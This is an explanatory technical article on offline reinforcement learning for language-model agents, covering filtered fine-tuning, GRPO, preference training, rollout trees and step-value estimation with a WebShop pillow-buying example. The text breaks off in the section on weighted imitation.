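# Offline reinforcement learning for language-model agents: learning from trajectories collected once

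## What does it mean to train a language agent offline?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system on a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new interaction with the environment during training. A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. It reads an instruction, takes an action such as a web search or a mouse click, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes or runs out of steps. Developers often improve such agents with online reinforcement learning, in which the model makes new attempts in the environment throughout training. In offline training, a developer collects the attempts once and trains the model only on those.

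### The agent and its task

The running example is the simulated shopping site from *WebShop* (2022), where an agent receives a written request and has to buy a matching product. The site computes the reward automatically. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) describes one request for double-sided, machine-washable decorative pillows, 28 by 28 inches, for under 30 dollars. The agent receives each page as text. It types a search on the first page, then clicks on products, sizes or colours, links to the next or previous page, and finally the purchase button. A perfect match earns a reward of 1.0. WebShop also gives partial credit for similar products, but for simplicity this example treats anything short of a perfect match as 0.

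Write $x$ for the instruction, $o_t$ for the page the agent receives at step $t$, and $a_t$ for its action, meaning the text it writes there, with both the reasoning and the click. The state is everything the agent has seen up to the decision:

$$s_t = (x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

*SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents from stored trajectories, defines the agent's history in this way. Other authors use the word "state" differently. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks, reserves it for the condition of the website, which the agent observes only in part. If the cheapest suitable pillow is on page three of the results and the agent never opened that page, the pillow is part of the website's state but not of the agent's history.

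A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the outcome. Its probability mixes the agent's choices with the site's responses:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = P(o_1 \mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

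Training can change the $\pi_\theta$ factors but not the $P$ factors, which describe how the shop responds to a click. The log is the fixed set of recorded trajectories. The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is the policy that produced the log. It may be a person, a stronger model, an earlier checkpoint of the same model, or an undocumented mixture.

The goal is to maximise the expected final reward:

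$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; \tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(\tau) \right]$$

In words, this is the average reward the policy would earn if it attempted the tasks itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that set out much of the field's vocabulary, keeps this goal for the offline case. Most of the difficulty of offline training arises because the expectation is over trajectories of the new policy, while the log holds trajectories of the old one.

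The reward here arrives only at the end, which is typical. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that many logs record whether a task succeeded but nothing about the individual steps. They prove that with one label per trajectory instead of one per step, the guaranteed bound on the gap to the best policy grows by an extra factor of the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

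### Turning attempts into updates

The simplest way to use a log is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce recorded actions by raising their probability. Developers normally filter first. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), for instance, a trajectory stays in the training pool only if its final program passes a strict acceptance test. With $\mathcal{D}^+$ for the trajectories that survive the filter, the loss is

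$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}^+} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Each step the agent took is one training example, with the history so far as the input and the agent's next action as the target. The history includes the pages the shop returned, but they are excluded from the loss because the agent doesn't need to learn to write web pages. Filtered SFT on the pillow task therefore raises the probability of every click in a successful purchase, including unnecessary ones.

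The policy gradient is the basic tool of reinforcement learning for language models. It gives the direction in which to move the weights so that expected reward rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R(\tau) - b\big) \right]$$

The $P$ factors drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$, so the learner needs only samples of what happened in the shop, not a model of how the shop works. The baseline $b$ is a typical reward for the task. Subtracting it makes the gradient less noisy while leaving it correct on average. It also gives an attempt that earns less than $b$ a negative weight, so the update makes the actions in that attempt less likely. The weight $R(\tau) - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action does than the average action in the same state or comparison group.

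Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project, gets its baseline by brute force. The current policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout's reward is compared with the group's. In the form given by *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \bar{R})^2}$$

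where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward. Suppose the agent tries the pillow task four times. It buys the right pillow once, buys the wrong size once, overspends once, and once runs out of steps. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Every token the model wrote in a rollout carries that rollout's number. If the overspending attempt began with an excellent search query, the update makes that query less likely too.

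The normalisation gives a lone success more weight than a success in an evenly split group, which the book lists as a bias of the method. If two of the four attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been $+1$ and $-1$. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions also differ. Dividing by $G-1$ inside the square root changes the example's values to 1.5 and $-0.5$. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, subtract the mean but skip the division, which gives 0.75 and $-0.25$.

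Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs without using advantages. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model.

### Distinctions that get mixed up

Training is online if new data comes in while the model trains, and offline if it doesn't. It is on-policy if the actions in the update came from the current policy, and off-policy if they came from another one. Training can be both off-policy and online, though people often treat the two distinctions as the same. Levine and colleagues describe a classic setting of this kind, in which the agent keeps a buffer of experience from all its earlier versions, trains on the whole buffer, and keeps adding to it.

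The reverse mixture, with on-policy actions and offline histories, also occurs. Diao and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into prefixes, each ending just before a decision. The current model writes several new responses at each prefix, and a fixed teacher model scores them. Nobody executes the actions. In the shop, this would mean cutting off an old attempt at the results page and having the current model propose four next clicks, none of which reaches the site. Diao and colleagues claim only that the actions are on-policy, since the recorded histories may differ from those the current model would reach by itself.

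Some authors use "on-policy" even more loosely. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a study of code models, applies a policy gradient to a log of human-written programs and argues that the data is effectively on-policy because the model learned from human text. This assumes that the distribution of programs in the log is similar to the model's own. The assumption may hold for many samples, and the paper limits its argument to those, but the log was still not sampled from the current policy.

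An agent trained offline can do worse than one trained online even when both learn from the same data. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, using 31 simulated control and game tasks. They trained one agent online, then gave its entire stored experience to a second agent that could not interact with the environment. A third agent, also offline, received the same training batches as the first in the same order. Both offline agents generally did worse than the online agent, mainly because they reached states the data did not cover, a case of distribution shift. These were not language agents, but the experiment separates the effect of collecting data from the effect of what the data contains.

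The remaining distinction, between imitation and reinforcement learning, concerns the training signal. Imitation trains a model to copy a demonstrator, while reinforcement learning trains it to increase a score. Imitation can be offline or online. Plain SFT on expert demonstrations is offline. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats on-policy distillation as online imitation, since the student model writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities on those answers toward the teacher's, without using a task reward.

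### Sorting the methods

Because the labels overlap so much, a reader learns more from finding out who chose the recorded actions, whether the environment runs during training, and how often new data replaces the old or is added to it.

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides SFT data for research agents by which model chose the actions. It distinguishes strong-to-weak distillation, where a more capable model chose them, from iterative self-evolution, where the model trains on its own output. A single agent can use both. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a web-research agent in two offline stages. They first used SFT on 33,000 filtered trajectories generated by proprietary models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, a strong model scored them, and the two best and two worst formed preference pairs for DPO, about 21,000 pairs in all. A single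 trajectory can also contain actions from two models. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student model starts a task and an expert model takes over partway, and the loss covers only the expert's part.

A paper's title is a less reliable guide to whether the environment runs during training. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects one batch of unfiltered attempts, then weights each action by an estimate of its usefulness, with no further interaction. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes its trajectories as offline, but it runs programs during training. It records up to three rounds of attempts at each programming problem and cuts the records into partial trajectories. The model being trained then writes one new program at each cut, and test cases grade it. The environment runs for only one step at a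 time, and the paper calls this stage online. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) goes further, training web agents with end-to-end reinforcement learning over whole multi-step tasks.

Training can fall between fully offline and fully online, depending on how often the data is refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues measure this by the number of weight updates, $s$, between synchronizations of the model that generates data with the model being trained. Fully online training has $s = 1$, and fully offline training has $s = \infty$. On maths problems and instruction following, they found that offline DPO performed clearly worse than fully online DPO, while DPO with occasional refreshes performed about as well. Those tasks end after one response, so the result may not hold for a fifteen-click purchase. Agent projects often refresh their data in rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026), a project on agents that operate a computer,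 adds newly verified trajectories to its training set in each round and restarts SFT from the same base checkpoint, before a final stage of online reinforcement learning.

| Method | Who chose the actions in the loss | Environment during training | New data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT on a log | A person, a stronger model or an earlier checkpoint | Off | None | First stage of the agent by Zhou and colleagues |
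| Weighted training on a log | The behaviour policy, in good and bad attempts alike | Off | None | AgentBrew, by Lyu and colleagues |
| Preference training on a log | Often the fine-tuned model, before this stage began | Off | None | Second stage of the agent by Zhou and colleagues |
| Fresh actions at logged states, scored by a teacher | The current model | Off | New actions, old histories | SAPD, by Diao and colleagues |
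| Fresh actions at logged states, executed once | The current model | On for one step | New actions, old histories | COBALT, by Chen and colleagues |
| Training in rounds | A mix of recent and older policies | On between rounds | A batch per round | SFT stage of *CUA-Master* |
| Full online RL | The current model, or one a few updates old | On for whole attempts | Throughout training | *WebAgent-R1* |

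### Does filtered SFT count as reinforcement learning?

Authors disagree about whether the first row counts as offline RL. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is filtered SFT on a model's own answers, as an offline RL method, and so does *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, instead holds that fitting action labels "remains supervised learning even when the policy collected them". *Agent Q* (2024), a project on web agents, uses filtered fine-tuning mostly as a baseline and reports that it tends to fall short of standard RL.

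There is a mathematical case for the inclusive view. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. The reasoning is short. Rewrite $J$ as an average over the log, with each trajectory weighted by how much likelier it is under the new policy than under the old one, and then apply the inequality $z \ge 1 + \log z$. For rewards of 0 or 1 this gives

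$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\beta}\left[ R(\tau)\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}\right) \right]$$

where $p_\beta$ is the trajectory distribution of the behaviour policy. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on $\theta$ is the log-probability of the agent's actions in successful trajectories, and maximising that is filtered SFT. The two sides are equal when the new policy matches the old one, and the bound loosens as they separate. Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to reweight the examples, which tightens the bound.

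Filtered SFT does use the reward, to decide which attempts to keep. But it gives a failed attempt a weight of zero, whereas GRPO would give it a negative weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the tradeoff. Dropping the negative examples keeps training stable because the objective then has an upper bound, but the agent never learns directly that a particular click was a mistake.

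### From batch RL to agents with live tools

Offline training predates language models. In 2005, Ernst and colleagues, and separately Riedmiller, published methods that learn from stored transitions by fitting a Q-function, an estimate of the future reward that follows an action in a state. Researchers called this batch reinforcement learning, but "batch" can also describe a learner that trains on one batch and then collects another. Lange and colleagues proposed the terms "pure" and "growing" batch learning in 2012 to distinguish the two, and Levine and colleagues settled on "offline" in their 2020 tutorial for the same reason. The terms are still confused enough that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, explains the differences between off-policy, batch and offline.

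The tutorial's examples were medical treatment, robots and dialogue, including a shopping chatbot that learns from recorded conversations. The Q-function approach proved hard to apply to large language models. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* reports that Snell and colleagues trained a value estimator on logged text in 2023 and found that extracting a policy from it was unstable. *Q-SFT*, which recasts Q-learning as a modified form of SFT, also identifies scaling to billions of parameters as the obstacle. Much recent work on logs for language agents therefore uses the tools described above: SFT, weighted policy gradients and DPO.

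Long tasks and live tools made the question pressing. Training on maths problems needs only the model and a checker, but a research question in Zhou and colleagues' data takes 11.2 tool calls on average, and online training repeats that process for every rollout in every group. When they ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent with live search, each training step took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 steps cost about 350 dollars in search fees. Bursts of simultaneous requests risked hitting the search provider's rate limits, and the web changes between updates. Programming agents don't incur search fees, but training them still takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project that used 288 GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model on multi-turn coding.

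Training online takes engineering work as well as money. Diao and colleagues stress the work of building environments and keeping them running, which grows with each new kind of task. Lyu and colleagues observe that many real applications have no faithful simulator and no verifier to check whether an attempt succeeded. Wrong purchases are harmless in WebShop because the store is simulated, but a real shop would ship the orders.

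## How is a tree of trajectories built, and what does it add?

A rollout tree combines several attempts at one task. It stores their shared beginnings, or prefixes, only once, and different continuations from the same state become sibling branches. Each node is a step of the agent, each path from the root to a leaf is a trajectory, and each leaf records that trajectory's outcome. In the pillow example, several attempts might begin with the same search and split on the results page, where one opens the first product and another goes to page two.

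A tree produces the same number of attempts with fewer generated steps, because each new branch reuses the steps before it. Trees also help tell good steps from bad ones, which GRPO can't do because it gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. For example, if two sibling branches share a search query and only one ends in the right purchase, the query can't be the reason for the difference.

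### Branching while the environment runs

The most direct way to build a tree is to save the environment partway through an attempt, restore it later, and let the agent try something else. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents this way. The agent first makes one complete attempt. The algorithm then picks the steps where the policy was least certain, restores the environment to each of those steps, samples other actions there, and continues from each action to the end of the attempt.

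Branching requires the restored environment to respond to every action with the same probabilities as the original, which He and colleagues state as an assumption. Files and running programs inside a container are fairly easy to copy, but a snapshot of the container does not include a database on someone else's server. If a purchase in one branch uses up the stock in such a database, the next branch starts from a different situation even though the agent's history is identical, and comparing the two is misleading. Where copying works, it takes little time compared with an attempt. He and colleagues measured 42 milliseconds per snapshot on WebShop, where an attempt took 11.4 seconds. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a snapshot took 1.9 seconds and an attempt about three minutes.

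A developer who cannot save the environment's state can replay the start of a trajectory and then continue it differently. The simplest version replays only text. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this version in a method called Tree-GRPO. The agent makes a few complete attempts, and the algorithm picks random steps in each. The model then receives the recorded text up to the end of a chosen step and writes a new continuation. The environment doesn't need to be restored because the agent's only tool is a search engine, whose results depend on the current query and not on earlier ones.

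In the shop, showing the model the text of an old results page does not put the browser on that page, so the developer would have to send the recorded clicks to the site again and check that each page comes back as it did the first time. This repeats the prefix's clicks, although the model doesn't have to write them again. It works if the site is deterministic. If a price has changed since the first attempt, the replay has reached a different state, and the new continuation doesn't belong under the old node.

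### Merging attempts after the fact

A developer can also build a tree from separate logged attempts, without running the environment. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, do this to train a strong model on a weaker model's attempts. The weak model tries each task many times with varied sampling settings, and a program inserts the trajectories into the tree one by one. If a new step has exactly the same action as an existing child of the current node, and the observations before the two actions are similar, the program reuses that child. Otherwise it starts a new branch. Two observations count as similar if the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings exceeds a threshold.

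The rule can separate equivalent actions and merge different states. Because actions must match exactly, searches for "28x28 decorative pillow" and "decorative pillow 28x28" become different branches even if the shop returns the same products. Observations only have to be similar, so two copies of a product page may merge even if the price was 29 dollars on one day and 31 on the next. In the merged state, the same purchase sometimes meets the 30-dollar limit and sometimes doesn't, so the learning algorithm treats the outcome as random even though it depends on the price.

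Matching the full text of the histories avoids that error. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train models inside agent harnesses, programs such as Claude Code that manage an agent's prompts, tools and retries. They record each call to the model separately, then attach it to the earlier call whose history forms the longest prefix of its input. Forks in the resulting tree often come from the harness rather than from the agent's decisions. The harness may have shortened a long history, started a subagent, or asked again after a malformed tool call. An abandoned retry becomes a leaf because no later call continues it. Song and colleagues remove these leaves, exclude the subagents' branches, and discard any rollout with too many leaves, since heavy branching usually means that generation kept failing.

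T-STAR, the method of Li, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees*, goes further and merges steps whose histories differ. It compares steps at the same depth in different attempts and requires two things before merging them. The histories must contain the same state-changing actions, and the policy must have nearly the same probabilities for its next action. T-STAR measures the second condition by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

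$$D_{\text{KL}}(s_i \,\|\, s_j) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_i)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_i)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_j)}$$

There are too many possible actions to sum over, so the method estimates the divergence from samples and merges when the estimate falls below a threshold.

Two states are safe to merge if the environment would respond to later actions in the same way and the agent would go on to act in the same way. T-STAR tests the first condition indirectly, by comparing past actions, and uses the divergence to test the second for the next action only. Both tests can miss important differences. For example, an agent that has misread the request may be equally likely to buy from the right pillow's page and the wrong one's, so its next-action probabilities agree even though one purchase earns 1 and the other 0. If the list of state-changing actions leaves out opening a product page,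 T-STAR merges the two states. If state 1 matches state 2 and state 2 matches state 3, T-STAR also merges all three, even when 1 and 3 differ by more than the threshold. Li and colleagues point out that the sampled estimate can be noisy when the policy spreads its probability over many actions.

### What shared prefixes save

The saving from branching follows from a short calculation. Take the cost of one full rollout of $T$ steps as 1, and let the agent make $M$ initial rollouts. From each of them, grow $N$ branches at steps chosen uniformly from 1 to $T-1$. A branch that starts after step $t$ needs $T-t$ new steps if it ends up as long as the original, so its average cost is

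$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{T-t}{T} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The total cost and the number of complete trajectories are therefore

$$C = M\left(1+\frac{N}{2}\right), \qquad K = M(1+N)$$

*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both expressions. With $M=2$ and $N=3$, the agent produces 8 trajectories on the budget of 5. The budget formula printed by Ji and colleagues leaves out a factor of $M$ in its second term, but the budgets in their experiments fit the version given here.

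The tree yields $2(1+N)/(2+N)$ trajectories for every full attempt's worth of generated text and tool calls. That is 1.6 for $N=3$, and it stays below 2 however many branches the developer adds. Branching only near the end would take less text and fewer tool calls, but the siblings would then share most of their decisions. The formula assumes that returning to a branch point takes no extra text or tool calls. If a developer has to replay the prefix's clicks, each branch needs as many clicks as a full attempt, and the tree saves only generated text.

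Eight trajectories from two trees are also less varied than eight separate attempts. They share only two opening searches, and if both are bad, all eight may fail. Ji and colleagues describe this tradeoff as a narrower scope of exploration.

Tree-GRPO uses the saving from shared prefixes online, growing new trees from the current policy throughout training. Ji and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require several searches. With a budget of four full rollouts per question, ordinary GRPO averaged 31.8% exact answers and Tree-GRPO 36.8%. Ordinary GRPO reached only 33.9% with four times that budget. The gain was 1.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for one with 14 billion. Gains were mostly smaller on questions that usually need one search, where there is hardly any prefix to share.

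The extra trajectories account for only part of the improvement. When Ji and colleagues built the same trees but compared each trajectory only with the whole group, as ordinary GRPO does, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%. The remaining 3 points of improvement came from also comparing each trajectory with the others in its tree.

### From final outcomes to step values

Comparisons within a tree can produce a score for each step even when the environment gives a reward only at the end. The value of a node is the average final reward the policy would earn by continuing from there. A leaf's value is its recorded reward, and every other node takes a weighted average of its children:

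$$V(s) = \sum_{c} w_c\, V(c), \qquad \sum_{c} w_c = 1$$

Suppose the agent has reached the results page of the shop. Branch A opens the first product, and 3 of its 4 leaves end in the right purchase. Branch B goes to the next page of results, and 1 of its 4 leaves succeeds. A is worth 0.75 and B is worth 0.25. If the policy chooses A 90% of the time, the results page is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

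The plain average over the eight leaves is 0.50, which would be the value of a policy that chose A and B equally often. Using it to compute advantages gives $+0.25$ for A and $-0.25$ for B. With the correct value, the advantages are $+0.05$ for A and $-0.45$ for B. The policy already prefers A, so choosing A is only slightly better than its usual behaviour, while choosing B is much worse.

The right weights depend on how the branches came about. If the developer deliberately tried A and B once each, the weights have to be the policy's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. If the developer sampled the branches from the policy, A already turns up more often, and each sampled branch should get the same weight. Using probabilities again would count the preference twice. Two samples from this policy give A twice with probability 0.81, one of each with probability 0.18, and B twice with probability 0.01.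 Equal weights give an expected value of

$$0.81 \times 0.75 + 0.18 \times 0.50 + 0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

Weighting the same samples by their probabilities raises the middle case from 0.50 to 0.70 and the expected value to about 0.74. Zou and colleagues weight sampled branches this way. They also use the probability of the agent's whole response, which tends to shrink as the response gets longer, so a short response can receive almost all the weight, leaving little for a longer sibling.

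*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weighted tree gives the same result on average as ordinary separate attempts under two conditions. First, every new action must come from the current policy. Second, the decision to branch and the weights must depend only on what happened before the branch. Equal weights meet the second condition if the developer fixes the number of branches in advance.

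Searching for good trajectories usually breaks that condition, because a search uses outcomes to decide where to try again. Suppose the policy succeeds from some state half the time, and the developer adds a second attempt only when the first one fails. If the first attempt succeeds, the estimated value is 1. If it fails, the estimate is the average of that failure and the second attempt, which is 0.25 in expectation. The expected estimate is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$, which is higher than the true value of 0.5. OPTS-TTPO chooses branch points after looking at outcomes, and Lu and colleagues bound the resulting bias rather than remove it. In deterministic environments, the method also passes the best child's value up the tree instead of the average. It keeps the average in random environments to avoid rewarding a branch that was only lucky.

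Merged logs of independent attempts need no separate weighting rule, because the frequency of each branch estimates the policy's probability of taking it. If nine of ten attempts went from the results page to A, that estimate is 0.9. Li and colleagues use such frequencies in T-STAR. The frequencies are less reliable in a tree like that of Ye and colleagues, who vary the sampling settings to make the attempts more diverse. In every case, the values describe the policy that generated the branches. If training later moved the agent from choosing A 90% of the time to 50%, the value of the results page under the new policy would be 0.50, even if everything below the fork stayed the same.

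### How many continuations a branch needs

A's 3 successes in 4 are weak evidence that A is better than B. With four leaves per branch, the standard error of each estimated success rate is about 0.22. The measured difference between the two rates is 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.31. Sixteen leaves per branch would halve these standard errors.

Merging attempts is one way to get more leaves under a node without new rollouts. Li and colleagues show that if $k$ trajectories pass through a node and proceed independently from there, their average outcome has $1/k$ the variance of a single outcome. This relies on the merge being correct. If T-STAR merges two states with values 1 and 0, more data makes the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong for both states.

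T-STAR improved on ordinary GRPO, raising a 3-billion-parameter model's success on WebShop from 36.2% to 39.6%. It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from the averaging, because T-STAR also has the model write corrected reasoning at forks where one branch succeeded and another failed. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Li and colleagues found that performance fell by 7.3% without the tree values and by 11.6% without the corrections, yet the full method beat its baselines there by at most 3.3 points. Removing either part therefore seems to leave the agent worse off than using no tree at all, so the two figures don't show how much each part contributed to the improvement.

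Some of the variation between leaves comes from the agent and some from the environment. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) separates uncertainty about which action is better from noise in what follows a given action. Trying another action reduces the uncertainty, while repeating the same action from the same state reduces the noise. If the shop randomly shows items as out of stock, one unlucky attempt can make a good click look bad, and the developer can correct the estimate only by executing that click repeatedly from the same state. Tree-GRPO starts its new continuations after a recorded observation, so any luck in that observation affects all of them.

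For a limited budget, Khomich and colleagues derive how many continuations to run after each action:

$$n \propto \frac{w\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\rVert\,\sigma}{\sqrt{c}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the state in training, the norm measures how strongly the action affects the gradient, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes that follow, and $c$ is the amount of resources needed to run a continuation. Important actions with unpredictable results get more repeats, and actions whose continuations need more resources get fewer.

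Khomich and colleagues also argue against choosing branch points by the policy's uncertainty alone, as He and colleagues do. An agent may be very uncertain about how to phrase a search when every phrasing leads to the same results, and branching there teaches it nothing. Their rule estimated the gradient more accurately than uncertainty-based or uniform branching in 9 of 13 simulated control environments. On maths problems with a single response, the choice of branch points made no clear difference. The results of He and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is still a good guide on WebShop. Branching at the most uncertain steps gave 67.8% success, compared with 64.5% for random steps and 60.8% for the least uncertain steps. Choosing steps with a separately trained value estimator, which is closer to what Khomich and colleagues recommend, gave 68.4%.

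### How often a shared step counts

Once each step has a score, it also needs a weight in training. In the eight-leaf tree, all eight trajectories share the opening search. He et al. weight each part of the tree by the number of leaves it supports, so the search counts eight times and each final click once. Song et al. count a shared step once per rollout, so that a rollout that split many times doesn't have more influence than one that didn't.

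Both choices make sense for their trees. In Branching Policy Optimization, the leaves are alternative continuations. If the agent had made eight separate attempts with the same opening, the search would have appeared eight times and each ending once, so counting by leaves keeps those proportions. In ClawGym II, the branches are parts of a single attempt that receives a single reward, so the learner counts the search once because the agent wrote it only once.

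Lu and colleagues keep the usual proportions without giving larger trees more influence. The opening search has a weight of 1, and each fork divides its weight equally among its children. In the example, A and B get 1/2 each, and the four endings under each of them get 1/8 each. The search has eight times the weight of an ending, just as it does when counting by leaves, but the two rules differ when the tree is uneven. If A has four leaves and B only one, because the developer wanted a better estimate of A, counting by leaves gives A four times the weight of B, while dividing at the fork gives them equal weight.

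Counting every step once in a tree of alternative futures gives too much weight to the endings. Lu and colleagues measured this effect on maths problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, comparing gradients from trees with a reference gradient from separate attempts. Without branching, the relative bias was 0.1251. With 15 extra continuations, it rose to 0.4884 when every step counted once, but stayed near 0.125 with divided weights. In a separate experiment on simulated robots, the full method improved on PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, by 18.7% on average, while a version without divided weights improved on it by 11.5%. Neither experiment involved an agent that uses tools. A tree can still help despite this bias. Zou and colleagues count each step once in such trees and report a gain of nearly 5 points over GRPO on research tasks with a 30-billion-parameter model.

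If all the trajectories in a tree share an opening search, comparing siblings can't show whether another search would have been better, whatever weights are used. The trajectories' advantages relative to the tree's average add up to zero, so they cancel out on the shared search, apart from adjustments for length. Tree-GRPO therefore adds a comparison with the other trees for the same question. Without that comparison, training collapsed with three leaves per tree but worked with seven.

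### Trees of skills

"Tree" has a second meaning in work on agent logs. In *X-Tree* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a node is a reusable routine, and its children are the consecutive parts of that routine. Filtering a report by date, for example, consists of filling in two dates and then clicking "apply". The children are not alternatives, so there are no sibling outcomes to compare or average.

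X-Tree finds these routines by counting, without using a language model. It first strips out specific values, so that typing any date into a date field becomes the same kind of action. It then repeatedly joins two neighbouring actions or routines, $u$ and $v$, choosing the pair with the highest score:

$$\mathcal{X}(u,v) = f_{uv}\,(\ell_u+\ell_v)\,\big(\text{succ}(uv)+\epsilon\big)$$

The score is the product of how often the pair occurs, how many basic actions it contains, and how often it occurs in successful attempts, with a small constant $\epsilon$ for smoothing. A pair must also occur often enough that joining it shortens the log overall.

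Offline training then uses each routine as a short exercise. The model receives the recorded history up to the start of the routine and writes the next action. If this matches the recorded action, the model receives the recorded observation and continues. The first mismatch ends the exercise. For a routine of $\ell$ steps and depth $d$ in the tree, the reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j} m_j + \alpha\,(1+\gamma d)\,c$$

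where $m_j$ is 1 if step $j$ matches and $c$ is 1 if all of them do. Cheng and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The date filter has three steps and a depth of 2, so completing it earns $0.7 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.3$. A model that fills in one date and then clicks "apply" too early earns $0.7/3 \approx 0.23$. GRPO compares these rewards across several tries at the same routine. The training signal is still agreement with the log, so an equally good way of filtering the report earns nothing from the point where it departs from the record.

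Cheng and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a log of about 7,900 trajectories. The GRPO versions used half the log for SFT and the other half for GRPO, while the SFT baselines used the whole log.

| Training method | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT, two passes through the log | 18.4 |
| SFT, four passes | 18.8 |
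| SFT, then GRPO on whole trajectories | 19.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO on random stretches of trajectories | 19.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO on a randomly merged tree | 17.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO on X-Tree routines, no completion bonus | 20.7 |
| Full X-Tree method | 22.9 |

The random tree is the most informative control. It has as many merges as X-Tree and uses the same reward, but it does slightly worse than SFT alone. The choice of pieces therefore matters, and cutting up trajectories doesn't explain the improvement by itself. The smaller differences are less certain because the benchmark version has 694 tasks, which gives a single run a standard error of about 1.5 points at these success rates. However, Cheng and colleagues average over three training runs and use the same tasks for every method. The benefit was largest on sites with repetitive procedures. On the shop-administration site, success rose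 from 22.9% with SFT to 29.3% with the full method. On the map site, where the main difficulty is wording the query, both methods solved 10.4% of the tasks.

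## How can an agent learn from recorded successes, failures and comparisons?

Filtered SFT trains the agent on every action in the successful attempts and ignores the failures, even a failure that began with a better search than the successful ones. Developers can use more of the information in the same log by weighting attempts or single actions differently in the loss, or by training on comparisons between a better and a worse choice.

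### From filtering to weights

All forms of weighted imitation share one loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Plain SFT sets every weight to 1. Filtering sets $w_t$ to 1 throughout a successful attempt and to 0 throughout a failed one.

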